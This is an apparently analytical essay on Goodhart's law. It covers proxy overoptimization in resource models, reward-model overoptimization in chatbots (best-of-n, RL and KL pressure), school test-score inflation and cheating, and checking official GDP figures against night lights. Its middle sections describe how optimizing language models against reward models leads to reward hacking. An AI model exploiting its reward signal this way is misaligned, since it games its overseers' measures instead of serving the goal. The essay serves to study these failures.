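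Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, which uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources. Neth makes no assumption about the route an optimizer takes. One that leaves beauty alone until it has to sacrifice it would pass through these points:

| Proxy (x) | Beauty (y) | Resources used | Goal (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.00 | 12 | 5.00 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 20 | 6.00 |
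| 4.10 | 1.50 | 20 | 5.60 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 20 | 4.25 |

The resources run out at (4, 2). From there, each small gain in happiness reduces beauty by about four times as much at first, and by about nineteen times as much by the end. Almost nine-tenths of the proxy's total rise comes before the turning point, and during the rest the goal loses seven-eighths of what it had gained.

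A study that stopped at (4, 2) would correctly report that the proxy had doubled and the goal had risen by half, and a perfect check measure would confirm this. But the study would not show that the goal would fall at the next step.

The starting point matters as much as the pressure. At (3, 3), the goal is already 6 and there are fewer spare resources. The goal can rise to about 6.58 before they run out, and then it falls to the same 4.25. Full pressure on the same proxy therefore leaves people slightly better off in one case and much worse off in the other. A world that started at (0, 4), with much beauty and no happiness, would behave like the perfectionist nail factory. It would run out of spare resources at (2, 4), where the goal is 6. The goal would then keep rising to about 6.64 as beauty was traded for happiness, before declining.

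### Does the goal have to fall in the end?

Neth took the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who argued in 2020 that overoptimization is guaranteed under a plausible condition. Their basic result assumes that every feature uses up resources and that the proxy leaves some features out. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

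This doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the set of states that are within society's budget and reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Nobody can then keep moving in one direction forever without either exceeding the budget or dropping below that level.

Neth thinks Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies it, yet for someone who starts at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 4.25 because beauty can't go below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. Rescaling x + y to run from 0 to 1 violates Compactness, even though the ranking of states is unchanged and the optimizer still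 ends up in the same bad state.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Fully optimizing the proxy then can't reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimizing the proxy then leads to a state worse than today's. The example satisfies Actual Balance if today's state is (3, 3), but not if it is (2, 2).

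Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, since it directly assumes that the optimizer ends up in states worse than the current one. It is still useful because it replaces a technical condition with a question people can argue about, which is whether losing some unmeasured part of the goal entirely would be worse than the status quo, however much the proxy improved. For a school target, the unmeasured part might be everything outside the test. The underlying theorem also requires that omitted features take resources to provide. When the actions that raise the proxy also produce the rest of the goal, an optimizer gains nothing by giving up the rest, so these cases are the place to look for real exceptions to Goodhart's law.

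Neth's result also applies only at the limit of full optimization. As he points out, working out how fast the harm arrives requires further assumptions about the optimizer's route. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a similar two-sided conclusion with a different argument. They prove in their model that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present level if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law shows that a safe range of pressure exists, but not where it lies for a particular proxy.

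### Turning up the pressure on a language model

Companies that make chatbots collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then optimize the chatbot against the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far this optimization can go before the answers get worse, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and called its scores the "gold" reward, though these scores are also a proxy for what people want. They then trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgements and tracked the gold score as they optimized against a proxy.

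They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger n means more pressure. In *reinforcement learning*, training gradually changes the chatbot so that its answers get higher proxy scores. For both methods, they measured pressure as the KL divergence, which is how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, in units called nats. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

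The gold score first rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 4 nats, with n around 150, the chatbot would have to write about 24 million answers to each question before the formula predicted no net benefit. Someone who tested it with a few hundred answers per question would conclude that the proxy worked.

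Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and called the result "a true advance prediction". Such a prediction is far better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards. α and β also changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the peak for a proxy of a given size was predictable. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, were more robust to optimization.

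If the proxy's errors had been independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives much the same explanation, that strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

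In this experiment, the proxy did not fail sooner with a more capable chatbot. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment compared only two sizes, though, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so their curves may not hold for systems that can.

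### Is KL divergence a good measure of pressure?

KL divergence works reasonably well as a measure of optimization within one method, but badly between methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the two. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A statement such as "this proxy survived 10 nats" therefore means little unless it names the method.

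Heavy tails cause a worse problem. Developers often penalize KL divergence during training to keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, the chatbot can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence stays close to zero. It only has to produce extremely overrated answers slightly more often than before. Measured by KL divergence, almost no optimization has taken place, yet the proxy score is enormous and the goal may be no higher than at the start.

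Kwa and colleagues examined whether two real reward models behave like this. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and with one they also scored 16,000 texts written by an ordinary chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest ones. These results suggest that the errors are thin-tailed but don't prove it, because they describe the scores rather than the gap between the scores and true quality. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors probably aren't independent of the goal. If the proxies in Gao's experiment were similar, dependence is a more likely cause of the fall in the gold score than heavy tails, since thin-tailed independent errors wouldn't have caused that fall.

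In best-of-n, optimization pressure depends on how the answer is chosen as well as on how many answers are sampled. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. Its theoretical bound implies that, with a flawed proxy, each n has a best degree of softness.

### Later experiments

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied many small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross and randomly generated networks of states. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. They defined optimization pressure as e^(−α), where α is the strength of a penalty or randomness that keeps the agent from pure maximization. Pressure runs from 0 to 1, where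 1 is full optimization, and they tested values up to 0.99. They counted a Goodhart drop whenever the true reward at full pressure was lower than its earlier peak.

The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in all. The researchers didn't choose these cases by their outcome, but the figure depends on which worlds and blends they included, so it isn't an estimate for hospitals or chatbots. Weak optimization pressure can hardly explain the other 80.7 per cent, where the agents came close to full optimization and the true reward still didn't drop. Karwowski and colleagues mention an earlier proof by Skalse and others that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, but optimizing a proxy without that guarantee evidently doesn't always lower the true reward.

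Their explanation is geometric. Each possible behavior corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and maximizing a reward means moving to the corner furthest in that reward's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small enough, both lead to the same corner, however strongly the proxy is optimized. Past a critical angle, the proxy leads to a different corner.

Later work on language models has mostly supported and extended Gao's curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a chatbot on human preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so their data don't settle which formula is right.

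Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theoretical model, the best possible improvement grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of usable comparisons, more pressure can't help. Ten times as much data therefore supports about 2.3 more nats of pressure, which in best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers.

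They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest proxy, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.992, but a plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 0.990. With noisy judgements, the logarithm fit very slightly better than the predicted form. For the larger proxies, tests favoured the square root. The "peak" was the best result with at most 8,192 answers, so a proxy still improving at that point would have had a higher true peak. The rule gives a limit on how much a chatbot can gain, but doesn't predict how far the gold score falls after the peak.

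The turning point depends on the particular proxy and its training data, so it moves when someone improves the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that periodically retraining the proxy on fresh judgements should raise the final gold score, provided their constants stay the same from round to round. Similarly, a target set for people might last longer if its designers keep repairing it. Its success would then be evidence for the repairs as much as for the original measure.

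### When is "not pushed hard enough" a fair reply?

A measure that succeeds under some optimization pressure does not always fail under more. With independent normal errors, there is no turning point past which further optimization makes the true outcome worse. In Karwowski's environments, no turning point appeared for most proxies, even under near-total optimization. Where one does exist, a sceptic has to predict it beforehand.

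Gao's experiment shows that this is possible, but that it depends heavily on knowing the right curve. Suppose researchers measure a gold score of 1.0 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. The gain per unit of d has dropped from 1.0 to 0.8, which hints that the score may eventually fall. If the best-of-n formula applies, the score will peak at d = 3, but if the reinforcement-learning formula applies, it will peak at nearly d = 12. Both sceptic and defender could therefore claim support from the early data while expecting very different results from further optimization.

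In Neth's example, starting from (2, 2), the goal rises by exactly one unit for each unit of the proxy until the resources run out, and then it falls sharply. A curve fitted to data from before the turning point would not reveal the coming fall, but someone who knew the budget could predict exactly where it would begin. A sceptic therefore does better to look for what the optimizer will have to give up next than to extrapolate a trend. If she can identify it and say how much slack remains, her doubt about a success deserves weight.

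A success at a known pressure shows that, for this proxy and this kind of optimizer, the turning point had not been reached at that pressure. This rules out any prediction of an earlier turning point.

Claims that a proxy failed need the same care. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran numerical calculations for log-normal error and found that the expected goal rose, fell, and then rose again, higher than before. They warn that the calculations may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. If the pattern is real, a researcher who stopped during the dip would report a Goodhart failure that more pressure would have reversed. Schools and hospitals have no equivalent of n or KL divergence, so people who say a target was pushed weakly or hard have to argue from the stakes and from what people could do to move the number.

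## Do test scores still measure learning when schools are judged by them?

Researchers can't raise the pressure on a teacher by a known number of nats, but they can judge it roughly by how much anyone stands to gain or lose from the score, whether a particular person's job depends on it, how long people have had to adapt, and what they could do to raise the score besides teaching better. American schools are a useful case because researchers have followed similar tests there under stakes ranging from almost none to the possible loss of a job.

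### When little depended on the scores

A teacher's *value-added* is the average improvement in her pupils' test scores over a year, adjusted for differences between classes such as the pupils' earlier scores. Critics doubted that it measured good teaching, because a teacher might raise scores just by coaching pupils for the test. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) tested this by linking the school records of about a million children in a large American city to federal tax records, which showed how the children fared as adults.

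The researchers rated each teacher on the pupils she had taught in other years. Otherwise, an unusually able class would have raised its teacher's rating and also gone on to earn more, whether or not she had taught it anything.

One school year with a teacher one standard deviation above average, at about the 84th percentile, raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent. It also raised the share in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 per cent. If the earnings gain lasted a whole career, it would be worth about $39,000 per pupil, or $7,000 in present value at age 12.

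Parents who seek out the best teachers may also help their children in other ways, so Chetty and colleagues made a second comparison using staff turnover. When a strong teacher leaves a school, the next year group isn't taught by her, but its families are much like those of the year before. This comparison gave almost the same effect on college attendance, 0.86 percentage points, but was too imprecise to be useful for earnings. The 1.3 per cent earnings estimate therefore depends on comparing classes and adjusting for what the records showed about the children.

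The economist Jesse Rothstein has also disputed the turnover comparison, arguing that changes in staff tended to coincide with changes in the pupils. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models*, defended value-added by citing four studies, two of them experiments, which found that it mainly reflects teachers' causal effects. Those studies concern effects on test scores, and there is less evidence for the link to adult earnings.

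A good teacher's effect on test scores faded quickly in the following grades, but her effect on earnings was about as large as the original gain in scores would predict. Anyone who checked the scores only against test results from a few years later would have wrongly concluded that she had made little lasting difference.

Chetty and colleagues call this setting a "low-stakes regime". Anyone who had turned 28 by 2011, when the tax records end, would normally have finished eighth grade by about 1997, several years before federal law required every state to judge schools by tests. So the earnings result shows that teachers' value-added tracked something important when they had little reason to inflate it.

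Even then, some teachers seem to have manipulated the scores. Chetty and colleagues left out the top 1 per cent of teachers by value-added because their results looked suspicious. These teachers' classes were more likely than others to have scores that rose sharply one year and fell sharply the next, and the teachers had very little effect on their pupils' later lives. Including them cut the estimated long-term effects by 10 to 30 per cent. Leaving out the bottom 1 per cent made hardly any difference. A district that gave a prize to its top scorers would therefore have rewarded the group whose scores were least informative, even though value-added was a good guide for the other 99 per cent.

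Chetty and colleagues warned that judging teachers by value-added could encourage cheating and teaching to the test, and they did not claim that their result would hold under higher stakes. They suggested repeating the study in a district that judged teachers this way. In their 2014 discussion, they wrote that there was still too little evidence to say how serious the problem was. On their web page about the research, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, they describe value-added as "one useful input" in identifying good teachers.

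They also calculated what a district could gain by replacing the lowest-rated 5 per cent of teachers, based on three years of scores, with average ones. Spread over all teachers, the benefit is about $9,250 per classroom, compared with about $700 per teacher in extra pay to compensate for the risk of dismissal. On those figures, the benefit would still exceed the extra pay if less accurate ratings reduced it by nine-tenths.

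But that calculation only covers how well the scores pick out weak teachers, not any change in how the other 95 per cent teach. In a class of 28, $9,250 is about $330 per pupil, which is roughly what each pupil would lose if the average teacher became worse by a twentieth of a standard deviation. The whole benefit could disappear if the threat of dismissal led everyone to do slightly more exam drill and slightly less useful teaching, or it could double if everyone worked slightly harder. I don't think we can predict which to expect using data from a low-stakes district.

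### Real gains and inflated gains

Daniel Koretz, an American researcher on educational testing, distinguishes gains in learning from *score inflation*, the part of a rise in scores that does not come from pupils knowing more. Inflation is possible because a test covers only a sample of a subject. People use the score to judge what pupils know of the whole subject, so it misleads them when teachers concentrate on the material tested.

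Suppose a mathematics course contains 100 skills and the test covers the same 40 every year. A pupil who knows half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones scores 50 per cent. Her teacher then spends more time on the tested skills, and she ends up knowing 36 of those 40, but only 20 of the other 60 instead of 30. Her score has risen to 90 per cent, but she knows only 56 skills in total, up from 50, so 6 points of the 40-point rise are real and 34 are inflation.

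Score inflation therefore doesn't always mean a Goodhart failure. This pupil has learned more mathematics than she would have otherwise, though far less than her score suggests. If she had lost 16 of the untested skills instead of 10, her overall knowledge would not have improved, and if she had lost more than 16, it would have declined. Her test score would be 90 per cent in all three cases.

Koretz sorts teachers' responses in a similar way. Working harder, teaching more and finding better methods produce real gains, while cheating only inflates scores. Shifting time towards tested material and coaching pupils on the format of the questions can do either. Moving time from something trivial to fractions may be worthwhile, but practice at spotting wrong answers in a multiple-choice test probably isn't, because it helps with little else.

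### The Texas miracle

Texas introduced its state test in 1990 and fully implemented it in 1994, testing reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 and in grade 10. Pupils had to pass to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the performance reviews of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions each year and set very similar ones the next year. The scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

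Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared scores on the state's own test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils nationwide. Nobody in a Texas school had much to gain from a good NAEP result. Outsiders ran the test, each pupil answered only some of the questions, and there were no results for individual pupils or schools.

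Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on Texas's state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Reading scores also rose in the rest of the country. Only white pupils improved more in Texas than elsewhere, and the difference was small, at 0.08 standard deviations.

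Texas did better in mathematics. Its fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, far more than the national average. Scores on the state test again rose much more, but those scores cover 1994 to 1998, so the two periods only partly overlap. In eighth grade, the NAEP gains were only slightly larger than the national average.

The results of the two tests differed most on the gap between black and white pupils. On the state test, the gap was shrinking fast, and by 1998 it was about half as large as on NAEP, where it was wide and had grown slightly. Klein and colleagues thought schools with many poor and minority pupils might be drilling more for the state test, which would make the gap seem to close. Some pupils had also hit the state test's ceiling, which could narrow the gap artificially because high scorers had no room to improve. But a ceiling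 would have held back the state gains, so it can't explain why they were larger than the NAEP gains.

They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on another mathematics test, so in this sample the state test failed to tell stronger schools from weaker ones, which was one of its main uses. It still helped to identify stronger pupils, since the correlation for individual pupils was 0.46.

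Twenty schools is a small sample. If they had been chosen at random, the true correlation between schools could have been as high as about 0.46, still well below 0.71. They weren't, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from them.

The statewide comparison is stronger, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the gain was inflation. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, and if Texas schools taught the state's own curriculum better, some of the improvement would not have shown up in NAEP scores. The bias could also go the other way. Texas excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities from NAEP, and more pupils were dropping out or repeating a grade, which would tend to raise the average without anyone learning more.

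Earlier that year, another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had been much more positive about Texas, finding that its pupils did better on NAEP than similar pupils in other states. *RAND versus RAND*, an article in the American education policy magazine Education Next, described the two reports as directly conflicting. Klein and colleagues had already said that the two teams asked different questions and used different data and methods. Texas schools could have been good compared with those in other states even if scores on the state test were badly inflated.

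Texas pupils' NAEP scores rose in both subjects, so these figures do not show that pupils were learning less. They are clearer evidence of score inflation than of a Goodhart failure. Pupils elsewhere improved about as much in reading, so there is little reason to credit the testing programme for those gains. Fourth-grade mathematics is the only subject where there is a decent case that unusual real progress accompanied the target.

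### Chicago and the teachers who cheated

Chicago raised the stakes at about the same time. Low-scoring pupils in certain grades had to repeat the year, and Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that the city put 71 elementary schools on academic probation in 1996–97. The city didn't replace the staff of any school for some years, but the threat was enough to create pressure. By 1997, teachers in the schools on probation said they were extremely worried about their jobs.

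In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Brian Jacob (2005) found that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply after Chicago began holding schools accountable for test scores, compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. These comparisons matter because Chicago's population was changing, and an influx of immigrants or middle-class families could have moved the average by itself. But younger pupils did no better than before on a separate, low-stakes state exam. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder.

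He also found that teachers placed more pupils in special education, held more back before they reached the grades that counted, and spent less time on science and social studies. Only the last is teaching to the test in the usual sense. Moving or delaying weak pupils changes who takes the test, so the average score can rise even if no pupil learns more than they otherwise would.

Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for classes with two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in scores followed by a large drop the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year,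 and that cheating increased in response to fairly small changes in incentives.

Even that much cheating can't account for gains like those in Texas. In the city that Chetty and colleagues studied, the classes that looked most suspicious by the first sign gained 0.47 standard deviations on average, then lost 0.42. If 5 per cent of classes gained that much through cheating, the average across all classes would rise by only about 0.02. Most inflation on the scale of Texas would have to come from what honest teachers do.

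### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to test pupils in reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 and hold schools accountable for the results. Some states already did this, so the law should have changed much less there. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compares changes in NAEP scores in those states with changes in states where the policy was new.

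By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also showed signs of improvement, especially among groups that had been doing badly. There was no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

The estimated size of the effect depends on the assumption that the two sets of states would otherwise have moved in parallel, but drilling for a state test does not easily explain a gain on NAEP. This is also the second time that fourth-grade mathematics stands out. This may be because children learn most of their mathematics at school, whereas reading depends more on what happens at home, so a school that makes an effort can raise mathematics scores faster. That would also make mathematics a fairer target, since schools could raise the score by teaching the subject well.

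### The pupils who counted and the pupils who didn't

An average gain can hide large differences between pupils. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's result depended heavily on how many pupils reached a pass mark called proficiency. Neal and Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design*, point out that this rewards teachers for helping children just below the mark and gives them little reason to help those well above it or with no prospect of reaching it soon. In Chicago, they found clear gains among fifth-graders in the middle but none among the weakest, both after the city's 1996 reforms and after the federal law.

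*Long-Run Impact of School Accountability On Educational Attainment and Earnings* (Deming and Jennings, 2012) observed that a decade of research on accountability had found both higher test scores and plenty of distorted behaviour, but that neither finding settles whether pupils were better off. The follow-up, *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues), therefore traced pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into college and work. Texas kept raising the pass rate that schools had to meet, so successive year groups in the same school could face different amounts of pressure.

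Schools at risk of being rated Low Performing, the worst grade, responded by raising scores on the state exams. Years later, their pupils were more likely to have gone to college and finished a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. For these schools, the test remained a useful target even though the state was putting strong pressure on them to raise scores.

Other schools were not at risk of the worst rating but could earn a better one. The pressure to do so had no overall effect on pupils' later lives, but it seriously harmed the lowest scorers, who completed less education and earned less. Education Next (2015) also reported that the losses occurred at schools seeking recognition for high performance.

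The difference probably arises because the easiest way to improve a rating varies between schools. A school where most pupils fail has to teach many of them to pass, because it can't hide them all. If nearly everyone passes, the school may only need to move a handful of failing pupils into special education, where their scores may not count. If so, the more serious threat did more good because it was harder to escape by manipulating the numbers.

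### Grading the pressure

The four questions separate the cases reasonably well.

| Setting | What depended on the scores | Whose job was at risk | Time to adapt | Ways to raise scores without more learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty's city, mostly 1990s | Little, for teachers | Hardly anyone's | Years, but little reason to | Cheating, apparently by a few |
| Texas, 1994–98 | Graduation, school ratings, staff reviews, some pay | Teachers and principals, indirectly | At least four years, with old questions published | Drilling question types, excluding weak pupils |
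| Chicago, from 1996–97 | Moving up a grade, probation for schools | Staff of schools on probation | Effects within a few years | Altering answers, holding pupils back |
| NAEP | Almost nothing | Nobody's | Irrelevant without a motive | Few, since outsiders ran it |

These grades do not form a single scale with an identifiable turning point. If they did, Deming's results would look backwards, because pupils gained where schools faced the worst rating and lost where schools were only trying for a better one. The available means of manipulating scores seem to matter at least as much as the stakes. Time matters too. Teachers who see newly published questions every spring learn which topics come up, so scores that look sound in a target's first year may be badly inflated by its fifth.

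A sceptic has good reason to dismiss Chetty's result as a case of weak pressure, because the researchers said so themselves and the stakes are on record. That objection doesn't apply to fourth-grade mathematics under No Child Left Behind or to the Texas high schools that feared the worst rating. In both cases, schools were under real pressure and pupils did better on something the schools weren't judged by. Texas reading results are good evidence that scores on a state test can become badly inflated, but they don't show that judging schools by tests stops children learning.

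School tests could serve as an example of a measure that survived targeting or of one that failed. A fair count would have to treat reading and mathematics in the same state as separate cases, and record separately what happened to pupils near the pass mark and to those far below it.

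## What if the ground truth is itself another proxy?

The evidence of score inflation in Texas comes mostly from NAEP, the low-stakes federal test. But NAEP also covers only a sample of each subject, and pupils with nothing at stake may not try very hard. To find out how well NAEP measures learning, researchers would have to compare it with something else, such as later exams or adult earnings, which have faults of their own. Gao's experiment with chatbots avoided this problem only because the researchers decided to treat the "gold" scores as the truth. Nobody can do that for learning, health or welfare, so every measure used as a check seems to need a check of its own.

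### The criterion problem

Psychologists often validate a test by correlating it with a *criterion*, an outcome the test should predict. If applicants who handle wooden blocks well turn out to be good workers, a test of that skill is useful to an employer, even though he doesn't care about the skill. The method works here because he cares about the criterion itself.

Checking one measure against another works less well for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss a test that uses patterns of dots. Psychologists want to know whether patients who count the dots are compulsively rigid, so they compare the results with psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the man straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be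 just as good a sign of rigidity, and calling the psychiatrist's opinion the criterion doesn't make it more accurate. The criterion problem is that a comparison with a second measure validates the first only if the second is known to be better. Looking for a better standard each time leads to what Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing a phrase, call "infinite frustration".

Their alternative was *construct validity*. A construct is the unobservable quality a test is meant to measure. Researchers state what they think the construct is and how it should affect things they can observe, then check whether the test behaves as that theory predicts.

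Suppose scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also sweat at a threat to their money, and their friends should describe them as tense. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to the careers students hope for. None of these comparisons is a final standard, but together they could make one theory much more believable than the other.

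Cronbach and Meehl also say that, strictly speaking, researchers validate an inference, not a test. This matters for targets because "schools with higher scores teach more" and "a school whose score has risen now teaches more" are separate inferences, and the first can be sound when the second is not. They also discuss coaching, twenty years before Goodhart's remark. A rise in scores from coaching counts in the test's favour if pupils' schoolwork improves too, and against it if only the scores rise.

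### When the check shares the error

Suppose a school's average score rises by 10 points after the school becomes accountable for it. Four of those points reflect new learning, and the other 6 come from practising the question types that appear every year. Researchers check the gain with a second test. If its questions are quite different, its average rises by 4 points, and they correctly conclude that 40 per cent of the gain is real. If it is similar enough to the first test that half of the gain from practice carries over, its average rises by 4 + 3 = 7 points, and 70 per cent of the gain looks real.

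The researchers see only the proxy's 10-point rise and the check's 7-point rise. If r is the real gain and s is the share of the inflation that the check picks up, the check rises by r + s(10 − r). A 7-point rise therefore fits different values of r, depending on s.

| Share of the inflation that the check picks up | Real gain if the check rises by 7 points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 25% | 6 |
| 50% | 4 |
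| 60% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 0 |

So the second test doesn't reveal the real gain unless someone can estimate how much of the distortion it shares.

The check that agreed best with the target in the past can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose the target is a test score that depends on knowledge, with a variance of 100 between pupils, and on a knack for this style of question, with a variance of 25. One possible check is another version of the same test, which depends on both and adds a little random error (a variance of 5). The other is an interview with a stranger, which depends only on knowledge but has more random error (a variance of 50). Before any coaching, the second test has a correlation of 0.98 with the target, and the interview has a correlation of 0.73. Coaching then adds 4 points of knowledge and 6 points of knack. In a large group, the average rises by 10 points on the second test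 and by 4 on the interview. The interview correctly measures the gain in knowledge, despite its lower correlation. The second test's correlation was higher partly because that test also depends on the knack that coaching improves.

Random error in the interview makes it less precise. Testing more pupils can fix that, but not a shared error.

### Checking economic growth from space

Governments like to report fast growth, and the statisticians who estimate GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, usually work for the government. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places with more economic activity tend to be brighter, and falsifying a growth figure doesn't change how bright they are.

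There is no fixed rate for converting light into GDP, so Martinez couldn't read true growth off the images. Instead, he used democracies as a baseline and asked whether the same growth in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. An earlier draft from April 2018, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, describes a regression of roughly this form:

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × autocracy + δ × autocracy × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect

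The country effects remove permanent differences between countries, and the year effects remove changes common to all countries. β is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 per cent change in light in the most democratic countries. δ is the extra elasticity in autocracies. If β were 0.3, 10 per cent more light would go with 3 per cent more reported GDP in a democracy. If the same increase in light went with 4.05 per cent more in a dictatorship, the dictatorship would be overstating its growth by 35 per cent, assuming that light and real activity move together the same way in both.

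The published estimate of the overstatement is about 35 per cent. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a country that grows by 2 per cent and reports 2.7. The published version used data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The earlier draft's data covered 179 countries and ended in 2008, and it put the overstatement in the most autocratic countries at between 15 and 30 per cent.

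In the draft, Martinez also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among low-income countries that had been eligible for grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, it appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify and no longer had a reason to look poor. It showed up in investment and government spending, for which national accounts rely on the government's own figures, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly confirm. He also discussed this role of third parties in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy.

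### How good are the lights?

Night lights are also a proxy, and economists have found many problems with them. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, describe an experiment in which researchers lit up dark wilderness to test what the older satellites could detect. They needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps with reflectors, and even then the satellites detected the light on only half the nights. A restaurant that stays open later and puts a few lights outside would probably not change the data. Across American counties from 2012 to 2019, a 1 per cent increase in the lit area was associated with 0.27 per cent more GDP, while a 1 per cent increase in the brightness of areas already lit was associated with only 0.03 per cent more.

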